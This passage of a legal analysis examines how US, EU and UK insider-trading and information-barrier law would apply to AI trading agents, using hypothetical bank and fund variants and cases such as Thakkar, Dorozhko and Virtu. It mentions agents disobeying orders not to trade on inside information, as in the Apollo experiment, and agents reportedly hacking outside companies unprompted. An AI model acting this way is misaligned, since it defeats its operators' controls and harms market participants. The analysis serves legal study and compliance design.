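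In 1995 Congress gave the SEC, but not private plaintiffs, the power to pursue people who help others violate the Securities Exchange Act. Section 20(e) of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers anyone who "knowingly or recklessly provides substantial assistance to another person in violation" of the Act, and makes the helper liable to the same extent as the person helped. The section required knowledge until 2010, when Congress added recklessness.

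Investors have tried to avoid *Central Bank* by arguing that the helper committed the fraud itself. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), a family of mutual funds had published prospectuses suggesting that it would discourage market timing, a legal trading practice that harms a fund's other investors. Janus Capital Group had created the funds, and one of its subsidiaries had helped write the prospectuses. New York's attorney general alleged that the company had secretly permitted market timing, and its stock fell nearly 25%. The U.S. Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that only the person with "ultimate authority" over a statement makes it. The Court compared the subsidiary to a speechwriter, who drafts words for which the speaker takes the credit or blame.

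Under the *Janus* test, what a model writes normally counts as the customer's statement. If the bank's agent drafts a letter assuring the bidder that its plan is safe, and the bank sends it, the bank makes the statement even if the model chose every word. The developer makes the statements in its own contracts and advertising. *Janus* matters less for the trade itself, because someone who trades silently makes no statement. In such cases the government relies on clauses (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which cover schemes and fraudulent practices.

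The Supreme Court read those clauses broadly in *Lorenzo v. SEC*. Francis Lorenzo, a vice president at an investment banking firm, sent investors false statements that his boss had supplied. The Court held, 6–2, that a person who spreads false statements with intent to defraud can violate clauses (a) and (c) even if he did not make them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lorenzo v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019). The law firm Pillsbury says the majority thought the case might have been harder if the defendant had been only tangentially involved, like a mailroom clerk. Kramer Levin's *The Supreme Court Broadens Liability for False Statements Under Rule 10b-5* notes that the SEC could already have charged Lorenzo with aiding his boss, but private plaintiffs may now try to use the scheme clauses against people who fall outside *Janus*.

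Choudhuri argues that AI fits the law on schemes both as a tool for manipulation and as an active spreader of deceptive information. AI can be such a tool, but spreading deceptive information creates liability only when there is intent to defraud, and current law does not attribute intent to software. The AI's developer usually has less to do with a customer's message than a mailroom clerk does, since none of the developer's employees handles it. But an engineer at the developer who deliberately linked the bank's deal files to the fund's orders, knowing what the link was for, would be taking part in the scheme.

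For most developers, then, the risk comes from section 20(e). Take variant A, and assume that the bank committed fraud because its employees knew the agent would use the deal files to trade. If the developer's engineers had installed the agent, and the bank had told them what the files contained and why it wanted the files connected to the fund's account, the SEC could charge the developer with knowingly helping. If the developer had delivered its standard product and never met the deal team, it would have known only that a bank had bought an AI agent.

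The SEC might answer that the developer was reckless, because experiments since 2023 have shown that a model may trade on a forbidden tip. But knowing that some customer's agent might do this is different from knowing about a fraud at this bank or ignoring obvious signs of one. The SEC would have a stronger argument if the bank's employees had already complained to the developer that the agent was trading on their clients' secrets.

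### The programmer who built a spoofer's tool

The government once tried to convict a programmer for what a customer did with his trading software. Jitesh Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a small company near Chicago that wrote programs for traders. In October 2011 he began work for Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the authorities later linked to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed. Sarao traded E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index. Like Michael Coscia, he was spoofing, which means placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

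A spoofer's main risk is that somebody fills one of his fake orders. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) describes how a function called "Back of Book" reduced that risk. The exchange filled orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis, and moved an order to the back of the queue if the trader increased its size, but not if he reduced it. When enough new orders arrived behind Sarao's order for 300 contracts, the program cut it to 299 and then raised it to 300 again, which put it last. If another trader still filled any part of the order, the program immediately canceled the rest.

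Sarao had asked that the program respond only to orders above a certain size, because constant one-contract changes "started to look a little strange". Thakkar noted in Edge's $24,200 contract that his customer "doesn't want to be hit on the join orders", meaning that he did not want them filled. Thakkar also knew high-frequency trading well, having served on a CFTC advisory subcommittee on the subject from 2012 to 2014.

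Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy to commit spoofing and two counts of aiding and abetting it. Sarao, who had pleaded guilty, testified for the government at the trial in Chicago in April 2019. Perkins Coie (2019) explains that for aiding and abetting, prosecutors had to prove that Thakkar gave Sarao substantial help and knew, or had reason to know, what the program was for.

Thakkar argued in his defense that the program had legitimate uses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*. His lawyer compared him to a salesman whose customer uses a cellphone in a drug deal. The comparison understates his role, since a phone salesman does not design the phone to the dealer's instructions. But Thakkar never traded, and Edge's fee was about 0.2% of the more than $13 million that Sarao made illegally.

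Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between him and Sarao. He called the rest of the case "thin" and refused to tell jurors that they could convict if Thakkar had deliberately avoided learning how Sarao would use the program. The jury deadlocked 10–2 in Thakkar's favor. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the Department of Justice moved to drop the case on April 23 and the judge agreed.

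The CFTC had paused its civil case during the prosecution and then resumed it. In August 2020 it agreed to permanently dismiss its claims against Thakkar, while his company, Edge, settled, according to *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* (Rosen, 2020). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in its *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) that Edge wrote the function knowing that its customer planned to spoof. Edge returned its $24,200 fee, paid a penalty of twice that amount, and accepted a two-year ban on programming for traders in CFTC-regulated markets.

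The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) quotes its enforcement director calling this a "case of first impression" that established civil liability for such help. That overstates the result, because Edge neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no judge had to rule on a contested case. The case did get the industry's attention. The lawyer Stacie Hartman wrote that derivatives traders had not understood that liability for spoofing might extend beyond market participants.

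### What the case implies for general-purpose tools

Prosecutors' best evidence against Thakkar was that he built the software to a customer's order. The evidence included emails, meetings and a written specification that made little sense for a trader who wanted his orders filled. A company that sells a general model to thousands of customers has no such discussions with most of them, and an agent that reads documents and places orders has far more lawful uses than a function for keeping orders unfilled. Ten of twelve jurors would not convict Thakkar, so prosecutors would have little chance of convicting the maker of a general assistant merely because a bank misused it.

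The SEC would have an easier task than the prosecutors did because it has a lower burden of proof and section 20(e) requires only recklessness. By contrast, the order against Edge was based on a provision of the commodities law that requires willful help.

A host may also hold the kind of evidence found in Thakkar's emails, because it stores the instructions that each customer gives its agent. Suppose the bank's instructions tell the agent to check the deal files before choosing the fund's investments, and the host's abuse monitoring flags those instructions. If an employee reads them and lets the bank continue, the host comes close to knowing assistance. A host that does no monitoring is negligent at most, unless it avoids looking because it suspects what it would find. The law therefore gives hosts some reason not to monitor their customers closely, although a regulator would want them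 to.

### When there is no violator to help

Sarao had pleaded guilty, so no one doubted that there was a crime for Thakkar to assist. In variant C, where the agent traded against the bank's order, there may be no crime for the developer to assist. Section 20(e) requires help to "another person in violation", but the bank lacked intent, the fund knew nothing, and the agent is not a person. Without a violator, the developer could not be liable under that section, even if its own tests had shown that the agent often disobeyed such orders and it had sold the agent without warning the bank. The bank might sue the developer for concealing the test results, but that claim would be about the sale of software, not insider trading.

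Federal criminal law closes part of this gap. Under section 2(b) of Title 18, a person who willfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime if he did it himself is guilty of that crime, even if the other person is innocent. This would cover a developer that secretly designed its agent to exploit banks' secrets, but not one that knew about a fault and failed to fix it.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

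A developer that isn't liable under federal fraud law may still face claims under state law. In California, AB 316 (now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code) would stop the developer, like the bank, from arguing as a defense that the AI acted autonomously. Lee and colleagues explain that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault.

If the bidder in variant C sued both companies in California, neither could argue that the agent had acted on its own, but each could blame the other. The developer would point out that the bank had given the agent an account with no human review of orders, and the bank would reply that the product had ignored a plain instruction. The developer could also argue that the trade was unforeseeable, though the published experiments make that hard to believe.

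AB 316 removes a defense but does not give the bidder a claim. The bidder has no contract with the developer, and courts usually reject negligence suits between strangers over purely financial losses. Lee and colleagues discuss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida let several claims about a chatbot's design proceed after a 14-year-old user died. But misuse of a merger plan is a different kind of harm, and the bidder may not have lost any money. The bank has a better claim against the developer under their contract.

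The law does not help the SEC, which must still prove scienter against a developer, as it must against the bank. A developer that denies intending a fraud is arguing that the government has failed to prove an element of the offense, not blaming the AI.

### Questions from Congress

On June 23, 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened accounts to outside AI agents, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins (Foster and Sherman 2026). They wrote that AI firms have so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework", although their systems make or enable important investment decisions. They asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and when a developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether developers must follow rules on selling or using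 customers' information, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. They requested written answers by July 31.

*Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) adds that the letter seeks clarity on the legal responsibilities of "AI agents themselves", which currently have none. The letter does not mention insider trading. Its question about customer information comes closest to variant B, but it concerns investors' personal and financial details, not a bank client's secrets.

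Another question is whether AI agents or their providers must act in the user's best interest. Such a duty would protect the fund in variant B, because the fund is the user, but it would not protect the bidder. It could even seem to require the agent to trade on the merger plan, because the trade earned the fund $260,000. The SEC rejected that reasoning for human brokers in *Cady, Roberts*, holding that a broker's duty to his customers does not entitle them to profit from inside information at the public's expense.

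## Liability that needs no fiduciary duty

Some rules don't require the government to find a person who owed loyalty to someone and betrayed it. A person who lies to obtain confidential information can violate Section 10(b) without owing anyone a duty. SEC Rule 14e-3 bars trading on nonpublic information about a tender offer, whatever the trader's relationship with the companies. European Union law bars trading on inside information and presumes that anyone who traded while holding such information used it. The drafters of these rules had human traders in mind. Manabat found no US statute or SEC rule aimed at insider trading by AI, so courts would have to apply the existing ones to software.

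### Lying to obtain a secret

In early October 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, who lived in Ukraine, opened an online brokerage account and deposited $42,500. IMS Health planned to release its quarterly earnings after the market closed on October 17 and had hired Thomson Financial to put the report online. A hacker began trying to break into Thomson's server at 8:06 that morning. At 2:15 p.m., minutes after Thomson received the figures, the hacker downloaded them. At 2:52 Dorozhko began spending almost all of the deposit on put options that would pay off only if IMS stock fell steeply within days. His purchases equaled about 90% of all the IMS puts bought in the previous six weeks. IMS reported earnings 28% below analysts' expectations, and the stock fell by about as much the next morning. Dorozhko sold within six minutes of the opening and made $286,457.

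The SEC alleged that Dorozhko was the hacker and asked a federal court to freeze the money. The trial judge refused because she read *Chiarella* and *O'Hagan* to mean that deception under Section 10(b) always involves a breach of fiduciary duty, and Dorozhko owed no such duty to either company. The Second Circuit rejected that reading in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). It reasoned that the Supreme Court cases concerned silence, and that a false statement is a different kind of fraud because everyone in business has a duty not to mislead.

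The appeals court then considered it plainly deceptive for a hacker to pose as an authorized user and steal what he finds. It was not sure that exploiting a weakness in the code to gain access was deceptive, "rather than being mere theft", and sent the case back for the judge to consider how the hacker had got in. Dorozhko did not oppose the SEC's later motion for judgment, so the two sides never litigated the point.

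The same court faced the distinction again in *United States v. Khalupsky* (2021). Hackers in Ukraine stole unpublished press releases from three newswires, and middlemen passed them to two traders, Vitaly Korchevsky and Vladislav Khalupsky, whose trades made more than $18 million. At one newswire, the hackers got in through SQL injection, which makes a database run an intruder's commands, and then used employees' stolen logins to reach more secure areas. The court held that each use of a stolen login was a misrepresentation, so it did not have to classify the SQL injection. It also held that the hackers did not need to deceive investors, because the theft directly prompted and enabled the trading.

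Other courts may disagree. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit said that a scheme is deceptive only if it breaches a duty of candid disclosure. The U.S. Attorney's Office argued in its *Brief for the United States* (2024) that a 2008 Supreme Court decision had undermined that view, and noted that only the Second Circuit had ruled on hacking in order to trade. The office was defending the conviction of Vladislav Klyushin, whose partners stole earnings reports from two firms that handle companies' filings. Of his 356 trades around earnings announcements, 343 involved customers of those two firms, though the firms had only 44% of the market.

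When Klyushin's bank asked about the remarkable timing of his trades, he credited Preston, a program that supposedly gathered public data and recommended trades. The bank tried a demonstration version and found that it did little more than display news and social media posts. Klyushin's excuse was the same kind as a trader's claim that he merely followed an AI system's analysis.

### When an AI agent breaks in

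During tests in 2026, AI agents entered the systems of outside companies. Hall's *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction. He asks how regulators would respond to a similar incident in the securities markets, and whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person was behind the crime.

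Suppose the fund runs its own agent and has no connection with the bank. While looking for investments, the agent breaks into the bidder's servers, finds the plan for the $50 merger, and buys 20,000 target shares. The misappropriation theory does not cover this, because nobody at the fund promised the bidder anything. Under *Dorozhko*, the result depends on how the agent got in. If it used an employee's stolen password, it misrepresented who was logging in. If it only exploited a flaw in the server's code, a court might call that mere theft. An agent that is good at finding such flaws has less need for stolen passwords, so greater hacking skill might reduce exposure under Section 10(b). But many break-ins combine both methods, as the one in *Khalupsky* did.

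The false login would be the fund's misrepresentation, not the agent's, just as an order the agent places is the fund's own. The *Janus* test leads to the same result, since the fund has ultimate authority over what its software sends. The courts in *Dorozhko* and *Khalupsky* accepted that a person can deceive a company through its computer, which weakens any objection by the fund that nobody was deceived because a login page holds no beliefs. Given those decisions, it would be strange to deny that a company can deceive someone through its own computer.

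Intent is harder to prove. If the fund's manager gave the agent hacking tools and told it to find information that nobody else had, a jury could find him at least reckless. If the agent was doing ordinary research and broke in unprompted, nobody at the fund meant to mislead the bidder. Knowing that other agents broke into companies in 2026 would probably not be enough to make the manager reckless.

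The manager's position changes if he reads the agent's log, learns of the break-in, and buys more shares before the announcement. Korchevsky, who had not hacked anything himself, was guilty because he joined the scheme and traded on press releases he knew hackers had stolen. But those hackers intended to deceive the newswires. The fund's manager could argue that his agent's login was false but not fraudulent, because no person intended it, so he traded on stolen information without joining a fraud. A court might answer that using information from the login once he knew it was false was itself fraudulent, but neither decision settles the point.

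*Dorozhko* can also help the government in cases without hacking. Suppose the bank's executives, to win the merger assignment, told the bidder that no trading system could read its files, although they knew the agent could. The bank would then have obtained the bidder's plan through a false statement. The SEC would not have to show that the engagement letter created a duty of trust, so a clause disclaiming a fiduciary duty to the bidder would not protect the bank.

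### If the merger becomes a tender offer

A shareholder who receives $50 in cash may not care whether the buyer uses a merger or a tender offer. For insider trading, the choice can decide the case. The SEC adopted Rule 14e-3 in 1980, a few months after the Supreme Court reversed Chiarella's conviction. It applies once a bidder has taken a "substantial step or steps" toward a tender offer. Nobody else who has material information about the offer may then trade the target's shares, or options on them, if both of these are true:

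- He knows or has reason to know that the information is nonpublic.
- He knows or has reason to know that it came, directly or indirectly, from the bidder, the target, or someone acting for either.

Under SEC Rule 14e-3, which restricts trading on nonpublic information about a tender offer, a person covered by the rule may trade only after the information and its source are public. A violation requires no promise, deception or benefit to a tipper. The rule exempts the bidder, which could not otherwise buy shares ahead of its own offer.

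In *United States v. Chestman* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld a broker's convictions under Rule 14e-3 but reversed his convictions under Rule 10b-5 for the same trades. In 1986 the president of the Waldbaum supermarket chain agreed to sell it through a tender offer at $50 a share. The news passed through relatives to his niece's husband, who told his broker, Robert Chestman. Chestman bought 3,000 shares for himself at $24.65 and 8,000 for clients, and the price soon reached $49. The court reversed the Rule 10b-5 convictions because the niece's husband owed his wife's family no fiduciary duty, which Rule 14e-3 does not require.

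The SEC's power to make such a rule comes from Section 14(e) of the Exchange Act, which bans fraud in tender offers and directs the commission to "define, and prescribe means reasonably designed to prevent" fraudulent practices. In *O'Hagan*, the appeals court struck down Rule 14e-3(a) because it covers trades that breach no duty. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the power to prevent fraud includes the power to ban some conduct that is not itself fraudulent. A person who trades on secret news of a tender offer has often obtained it through a breach of confidence, but that breach is hard to prove.

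The Court upheld the rule only for trades like O'Hagan's. It left open whether the SEC may use the rule against warehousing, in which a bidder tells friendly investors about its plan so that they can buy shares early. The Court also deferred to the SEC under *Chevron*, which it has since overruled. The overruling is a weaker objection to this rule than to Rule 10b5-1, because the Court said in *Loper Bright* that its earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions remain good law, and Section 14(e) expressly authorizes the SEC to define fraudulent practices.

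Now suppose the bidder plans a tender offer at $50. The bank's work on the offer papers is very likely a substantial step, because courts have accepted less. In *SEC v. Ginsburg* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that a meeting of executives, followed by due diligence and a confidentiality agreement, was enough. The court also held that the defendant need not know that the deal will be a tender offer.

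In variant A, where one agent had access to both the bidder's files and the fund's account, the bank received the plan from the bidder and bought the target's shares for a client. The SEC would not need to interpret the engagement letter or show that the bank's promise was a sham.

The tender offer makes a bigger difference in Variant C, where the bank told the agent not to trade. In the merger, that instruction is strong evidence that the bank did not mean to deceive anyone. In a tender offer, the SEC need not prove deception, and the bankers knew that the plan was secret and where it came from. The bank would have to rely on a defense in paragraph (b), which resembles the one for firms in Rule 10b5-1 and also requires reasonable policies. The instruction is a policy, but the bank could also have blocked trades in the target's shares, and a court might find it unreasonable to rely on the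 instruction alone.

The bank might also argue that liability requires guilty intent, or scienter. Courts disagree on whether Section 14(e) requires it. The Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that negligence was enough in a case about misleading statements, while other courts have required more. A criminal conviction would require a willful violation, but the SEC could seek the same civil penalty as in an ordinary insider trading case. If the SEC proved that the bank violated the rule, it could also pursue the fund as a relief defendant, and the fund could lose a profit it would probably keep if the deal were a merger.

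In variant B, where the bank and the fund share only a developer, the fund's manager neither knew nor had reason to know of the plan when the agent bought the shares, so the fund did not violate the rule. If the agent then told him about the offer, the rule would bar him from buying more, even if tipping law would allow it because nobody benefited from the leak.

Paragraph (d) of the rule bans passing on secret information about a tender offer when it is reasonably foreseeable that someone will trade on it illegally. The ban could cover an engineer at the developer who knows that one customer's tender plans are reaching other customers' trading agents. The ban does not cover a developer whose staff have no reason to know what is in the files.

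The rule is also limited to the target's securities, so the agent could still buy 35,000 shares of the target's closest rival without violating it.

### Possession and use in European law

EU law rests on the idea that investors should trade on an equal footing, which is close to the idea the Supreme Court rejected in *Chiarella*. Sack and Ronald (2024) explain in *Duty Bound* that the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 requires no breach of duty. Under Article 8, a person commits insider dealing if he "possesses inside information and uses that information" to trade securities to which it relates. The article covers people who obtain the information through their work, their shareholding or a crime, and anyone else who knows or ought to know that it is inside information. It therefore covers a hacker whether he got the information by lying or by exploiting a security flaw.

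The regulation applies to securities that trade on EU markets, even if the trader is elsewhere, so it would govern the bank example if the target's shares also traded in Frankfurt. It could also cover the purchase of the rival's shares, because the information has to relate to a company only "directly or indirectly", though it must also be precise and likely to move that company's share price significantly. An employer's trading policy, which was very important in *Panuwat*, would not determine the result.

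The presumption of use comes from the European Court of Justice's decision in *Spector Photo Group* (2009), under an earlier directive. Spector, a Belgian company, had bought its own shares for an employee option plan shortly before publishing news about its results and business. The Belgian regulator fined the company €80,000 and one of its managers €20,000. The court held that the law presumes an insider who trades while holding inside information has used it, because such information normally becomes part of the decision to trade. The regulator need not prove intent, but the insider may rebut the presumption.

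### Poelzig and Dittrich's "compliance by design"

This structure suits cases in which no human saw the secret, since it asks less about anyone's state of mind. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, work out how it would apply to an AI system that trades autonomously:

1. **The AI is not bound by the ban.** The regulation addresses natural and legal persons, and an AI system is neither.
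2. **Its trades are the user's trades.** The regulation is meant to apply uniformly, so national law cannot decide this. Article 9 treats a company as responsible for trades that its employees make on its behalf, and the same should hold when software takes an employee's place.
3. **Its information is the user's information.** Article 8(1) refers to a person who "possesses" information, not one who knows it. The user possesses a document once the AI has taken it in as input, even if no human has read it. A file that the AI could have found but did not read is not enough.
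4. **The law then presumes use.** The user could hardly ever rebut this, because nobody can reconstruct why a complex model made a trade. Firms would have to give up their most powerful systems or risk severe penalties.
5. **Good safeguards should rebut the presumption.** Article 9(1) already protects a company that keeps inside information away from the people who trade for it. Courts should extend this to companies that use AI and, by analogy, to individuals. A user who has taken reasonable technical measures to keep inside information out of the system would not be liable if it traded on some anyway.

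Poelzig and Dittrich call the last step a "compliance by design" defense and suggest data governance, access controls and continuous monitoring as safeguards. Which safeguards are reasonable would depend on the state of the art, the risk and the cost. The dispute would then be about what the user built, which is easier to prove than what the model did with a document.

The argument applies only to information that goes into a system. An agent that predicts a takeover from satellite images and public posts has not used inside information, because the regulation's preamble protects research based on publicly available data. But a system can take in inside information without the user's help. In *Accountable AI and Insider Trading*, Poelzig and Dittrich, citing Colesanti (2025), mention that an AI might hack past security measures.

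The first three steps fit variant A well. The agent took in the merger plan and bought the shares, so the bank possessed the plan and traded, and it had no safeguard to cite. Several objections arise in the other variants.

Article 9(1) requires arrangements that "effectively ensure" that the people who decide on a trade do not have the information. If the bank's agent read the plan and traded on it, the arrangements were not effective. Poelzig and Dittrich reply, in substance, that the article exists to protect companies whose employees break the rules despite proper precautions. But their test is also demanding for the bank in variant C, because it depends on whether the bank kept the plan out of the trading system, and the bank deliberately gave the agent the plan and then told it not to use it.

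They may also exaggerate how hard it is to rebut the presumption. A firm that kept the right records could try to rebut it by rerunning the agent's decision without the merger plan. This would reduce the need for a new defense, though a small firm may not be able to afford the tests.

Variant B is a harder test of the third step. The bank's plan was in the agent's memory when the agent traded for the fund, so on Poelzig and Dittrich's reading the fund possessed it. But the fund did not obtain the plan through its own work or a crime in any ordinary sense, so it would be liable only if it knew or ought to have known that it had inside information. Its manager did not know, and a developer had promised him an agent with an empty memory. If a court nonetheless found that the fund was covered, "compliance by design" would be an odd defense, because the fund did not design the agent. The court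 would have to ask whether the fund chose its supplier carefully and checked what was in the agent's memory.

Finally, a violation may go unpunished. EU countries must allow fines of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for companies that commit insider dealing, far above the American maximum in the bank example. But Poelzig and Dittrich acknowledge that Germany requires fault for both criminal penalties and administrative fines. They think authorities may be unable to prove intent, recklessness or even negligence if nobody could predict what an autonomous system would do. This argument seems too generous to the bank in variant A, which could easily foresee what its agent might do with the files, but it is more convincing for the fund in variant B.

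### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the Market Abuse Regulation when it left the EU, with nearly the same Articles 8 and 9. *Spector* remains part of UK law unless a higher court departs from it. To explain what counts as public information, the Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces the regulation, gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and tells his broker to sell the owner's shares. An AI agent that spots the fire in a satellite image anyone can obtain is in much the same position.

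British criminal law differs more. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1993, only an individual can commit insider dealing, and he must know that he has inside information and that it came from an inside source. A prosecutor could not charge the bank or the fund with that offense in any variant, and could charge a manager only if the manager knew about the merger plan.

### The bank, the fund and the developer under each rule

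The table assumes civil cases and, for Rule 14e-3, that the bidder makes a tender offer.

| Rule | Bank | Fund | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception to obtain a secret (*Dorozhko*) | Liable only if it lied to get the plan and the other elements are met | Not liable in A, B or C; could be liable if its own agent logged in under a false identity and someone there had the required intent | Liable only if it lied to get customers' files and had a culpable part in the trade |
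| Rule 14e-3 | A: probably liable. B: did not trade. C: liable unless its safeguards were reasonable | Not liable while its manager knows nothing, but may have to give up the profit in A and C | B: possibly liable if its staff knew that tender plans were reaching trading accounts |
| Market Abuse Regulation | A: probably liable. B: did not trade. C: depends on its safeguards | B: depends on whether a court accepts Poelzig and Dittrich's view of possession | Did not trade, but may be liable for unlawful disclosure in B |

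In variant C, the bank would probably owe no penalty in the United States if the deal were a merger. If the deal were a tender offer, or if the shares also traded in Frankfurt, the bank would have to defend its safeguards, of which its order to the agent would be only one.

The developer is the least exposed, because most of these rules apply to whoever trades. The main exception in Europe is Article 10 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which bars a person who possesses inside information from disclosing it except in the normal course of their work. Unlike American tipping law, it applies even if the person gains nothing. In variant B, a regulator could argue that the developer disclosed the bank's plan to the fund through the shared memory. The developer would reply that it never possessed the plan, because the bank was the agent's user when the agent read it. Poelzig and Dittrich's third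 step supports that reply, since it attributes the information an AI system receives to the system's user.

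## The duty to control access to inside information

Insider trading law applies once somebody has traded or passed on a secret, but two federal statutes apply earlier. They require brokers and investment advisers to guard against the misuse of inside information, and a firm can violate them even if nobody trades. In variant A, the bank gave one agent both the bidder's files and the fund's account. The two statutes are the simplest basis for a case against the bank because the SEC would not have to prove that anyone intended a fraud.

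### Sections 15(g) and 204A

Section 15(g) of the Exchange Act requires every registered broker or dealer to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse of MNPI by the firm or anyone associated with it. The policies must suit the nature of the firm's business. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act puts the same duty on investment advisers. Congress added section 204A in the 1988 law that created the insider trading penalties in section 21A.

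An investment bank that arranges mergers and manages a fund must normally register for both activities, so both sections would cover the bank in variant A. A firm can violate either section without a trade, a victim or an intent to deceive. The duty also falls on the firm itself, so it does not matter whether software can legally be an agent or whose knowledge counts as the firm's.

The bank has one textual argument. Its policies have to prevent only misuse "in violation of" the securities laws. If the agent buys the target's shares and nobody at the bank intended a fraud, the purchase may not break those laws, so the bank could argue that it needed no policy against such a purchase. This argument is weak because an employee could use the same access to trade deliberately, and the bank has to guard against that.

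### Virtu's shared passwords

The SEC's most useful recent case under section 15(g) involved Virtu Americas, a broker-dealer that executed orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. According to the SEC (2023), from January 2018 to April 2019 almost anyone at the firm and its affiliates could open a database of customers' completed trades with two widely shared usernames and passwords. The database listed the customer, the security, the price and volume, and whether the customer had bought or sold. A Virtu trader could have seen that an institution had been buying a stock all day, guessed that it would continue the next day, and bought first.

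The SEC also alleged that Virtu had told customers that only employees who needed this information could see it. The agency sued Virtu Americas under section 15(g), and both the firm and its parent under two antifraud provisions that require only negligence. It did not allege that any trader had used the data. Sidley (2023) contrasts this with a 2011 case under section 15(g), in which the SEC alleged that traders had used customers' information.

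Virtu asked the court to dismiss the case for this reason (Corso, 2023, *Virtu Attacks SEC's 'Hypothetical' Information Security Suit*). The judge refused in August 2024. He wanted evidence on whether the firm had designed reasonable safeguards (Scharf, 2024, *Virtu Financial Can't Cut Down SEC's Information Security Suit*). Lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that no earlier decision on section 15(g) was on point.

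The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) records a consent judgment of December 2, 2025, in which Virtu Americas accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a permanent injunction against violating section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) notes that the current SEC has often preferred traditional fraud cases to technical ones, but here it dropped the fraud claims and kept the claim about policies.

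Gesmer Updegrove expects early AI cases to resemble this one, with the SEC comparing a firm's promises with its actual controls. That seems likely. The case shows that a 15(g) claim can survive a motion to dismiss without any alleged misuse, but it is a limited precedent because it settled before a court decided what a reasonable barrier would have been.

### Two advisers with the wrong policies

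In 2024 the SEC settled two cases under section 204A without alleging insider trading. In one, Marathon Asset Management invested in the debt of struggling companies and often joined committees of their creditors. While on one such committee in 2020, it consulted financial advisers who had access to MNPI. Marathon had an insider trading policy, but the SEC found that it did not address the risk of receiving MNPI from such advisers. The firm paid $1.5 million, although Alston & Bird (2024) note that no trading occurred. Law360 reports that the commissioners voted 5–0.

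Sound Point Capital managed collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are pools of corporate loans that investors buy in slices. It sold parts of two slices while it had confidential information about a company whose loans were in the pools. Proskauer reports that when the information became public, the loans lost more than half their value and the slices fell by about 11%. The portfolio manager had gotten the compliance department's approval first, but Sound Point still paid $1.8 million because it had no written policy on confidential information about loans inside a CLO. WilmerHale (2024) observes that policies like Sound Point's had previously been enough to avoid a penalty.

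These cases suggest that a bank cannot rely on a general insider trading policy that it wrote before it had AI agents. *Marathon* is also somewhat relevant to variant B, where the fund's manager received a secret through a supplier. He had less warning than Marathon, which knew what work its advisers did. But a registered adviser that never asks whether a hosted agent's memory carries over between customers has a similar gap in its policies.

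Each firm also paid a penalty larger than the $780,000 that the bank could owe for insider trading on a profit of $260,000.

### What a barrier means for an AI agent

A traditional information barrier keeps inside information from traders. The people who manage the fund sit apart from the deal team and cannot open its files, so they have none to misuse. When one agent reads both teams' files, the bank has to use software to keep the deal team's information out of the agent's work for the fund.

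The two sides can use the same model as long as nobody trains it on the deal files, because reading a document does not change a model's weights. But each side needs its own running copy, or instance, with its own memory and document store. Michael and colleagues suggest dividing data by deal team, strategy, issuer or contractual restriction, and encrypting restricted data separately. They also warn that employees on one side of the barrier should not be able to use the other side's model. A portfolio manager who can question the deal team's agent could learn what is in its files without opening them.

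The systems that store the files should enforce access permissions. If the trading agent's login cannot open the deal folder, the agent's own choices matter much less. A common shortcut is to let an agent work under the login of whichever employee started it. An agent started by an executive who oversees both the trading and deal departments would then have access to both departments' files.

Logs should record which files each instance read and which orders it placed. They let compliance staff spot purchases of securities in a company whose files an agent has opened, though logs alone do not prevent such trades. They also help the bank prove that it enforced its policy.

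The last control is a restricted list, which names the securities that a firm may not trade and lets its order system reject orders for them. It would have stopped the purchase of 20,000 target shares, but not the purchase of the rival's shares. An agent that suddenly cannot buy the target may also infer that the bank is working on a deal, so firms often keep sensitive names on a confidential watch list and review trades in them afterward. That review may come too late if the agent already has the merger plan.

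The bank in variant A had none of these controls, so the SEC could have brought its case as soon as the bank connected the agent to both the files and the account. If the bank had carefully separated the files from the account and an unforeseen fault had joined them, it would have a good defense. Michael and colleagues stress that reasonableness does not mean perfection and note that it depends partly on industry practice, which is still forming for AI. The European proposal for "compliance by design" would let a firm cite such safeguards as a defense to insider dealing, whereas in the United States a firm can violate the law just by lacking them.

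### Why an instruction is weak evidence of a barrier

The bank in variant C did have a written rule ordering the agent not to trade on the merger. But the agent still knew about the merger and could still trade, so the bank relied on it not to use what it knew. In the Apollo experiment, GPT-4 sometimes disobeyed such an order. Even an obedient agent may buy the target's shares for unrelated reasons while the merger plan is in its memory. Where courts require only awareness of the inside information, the bank would then have to argue about whose awareness counts.

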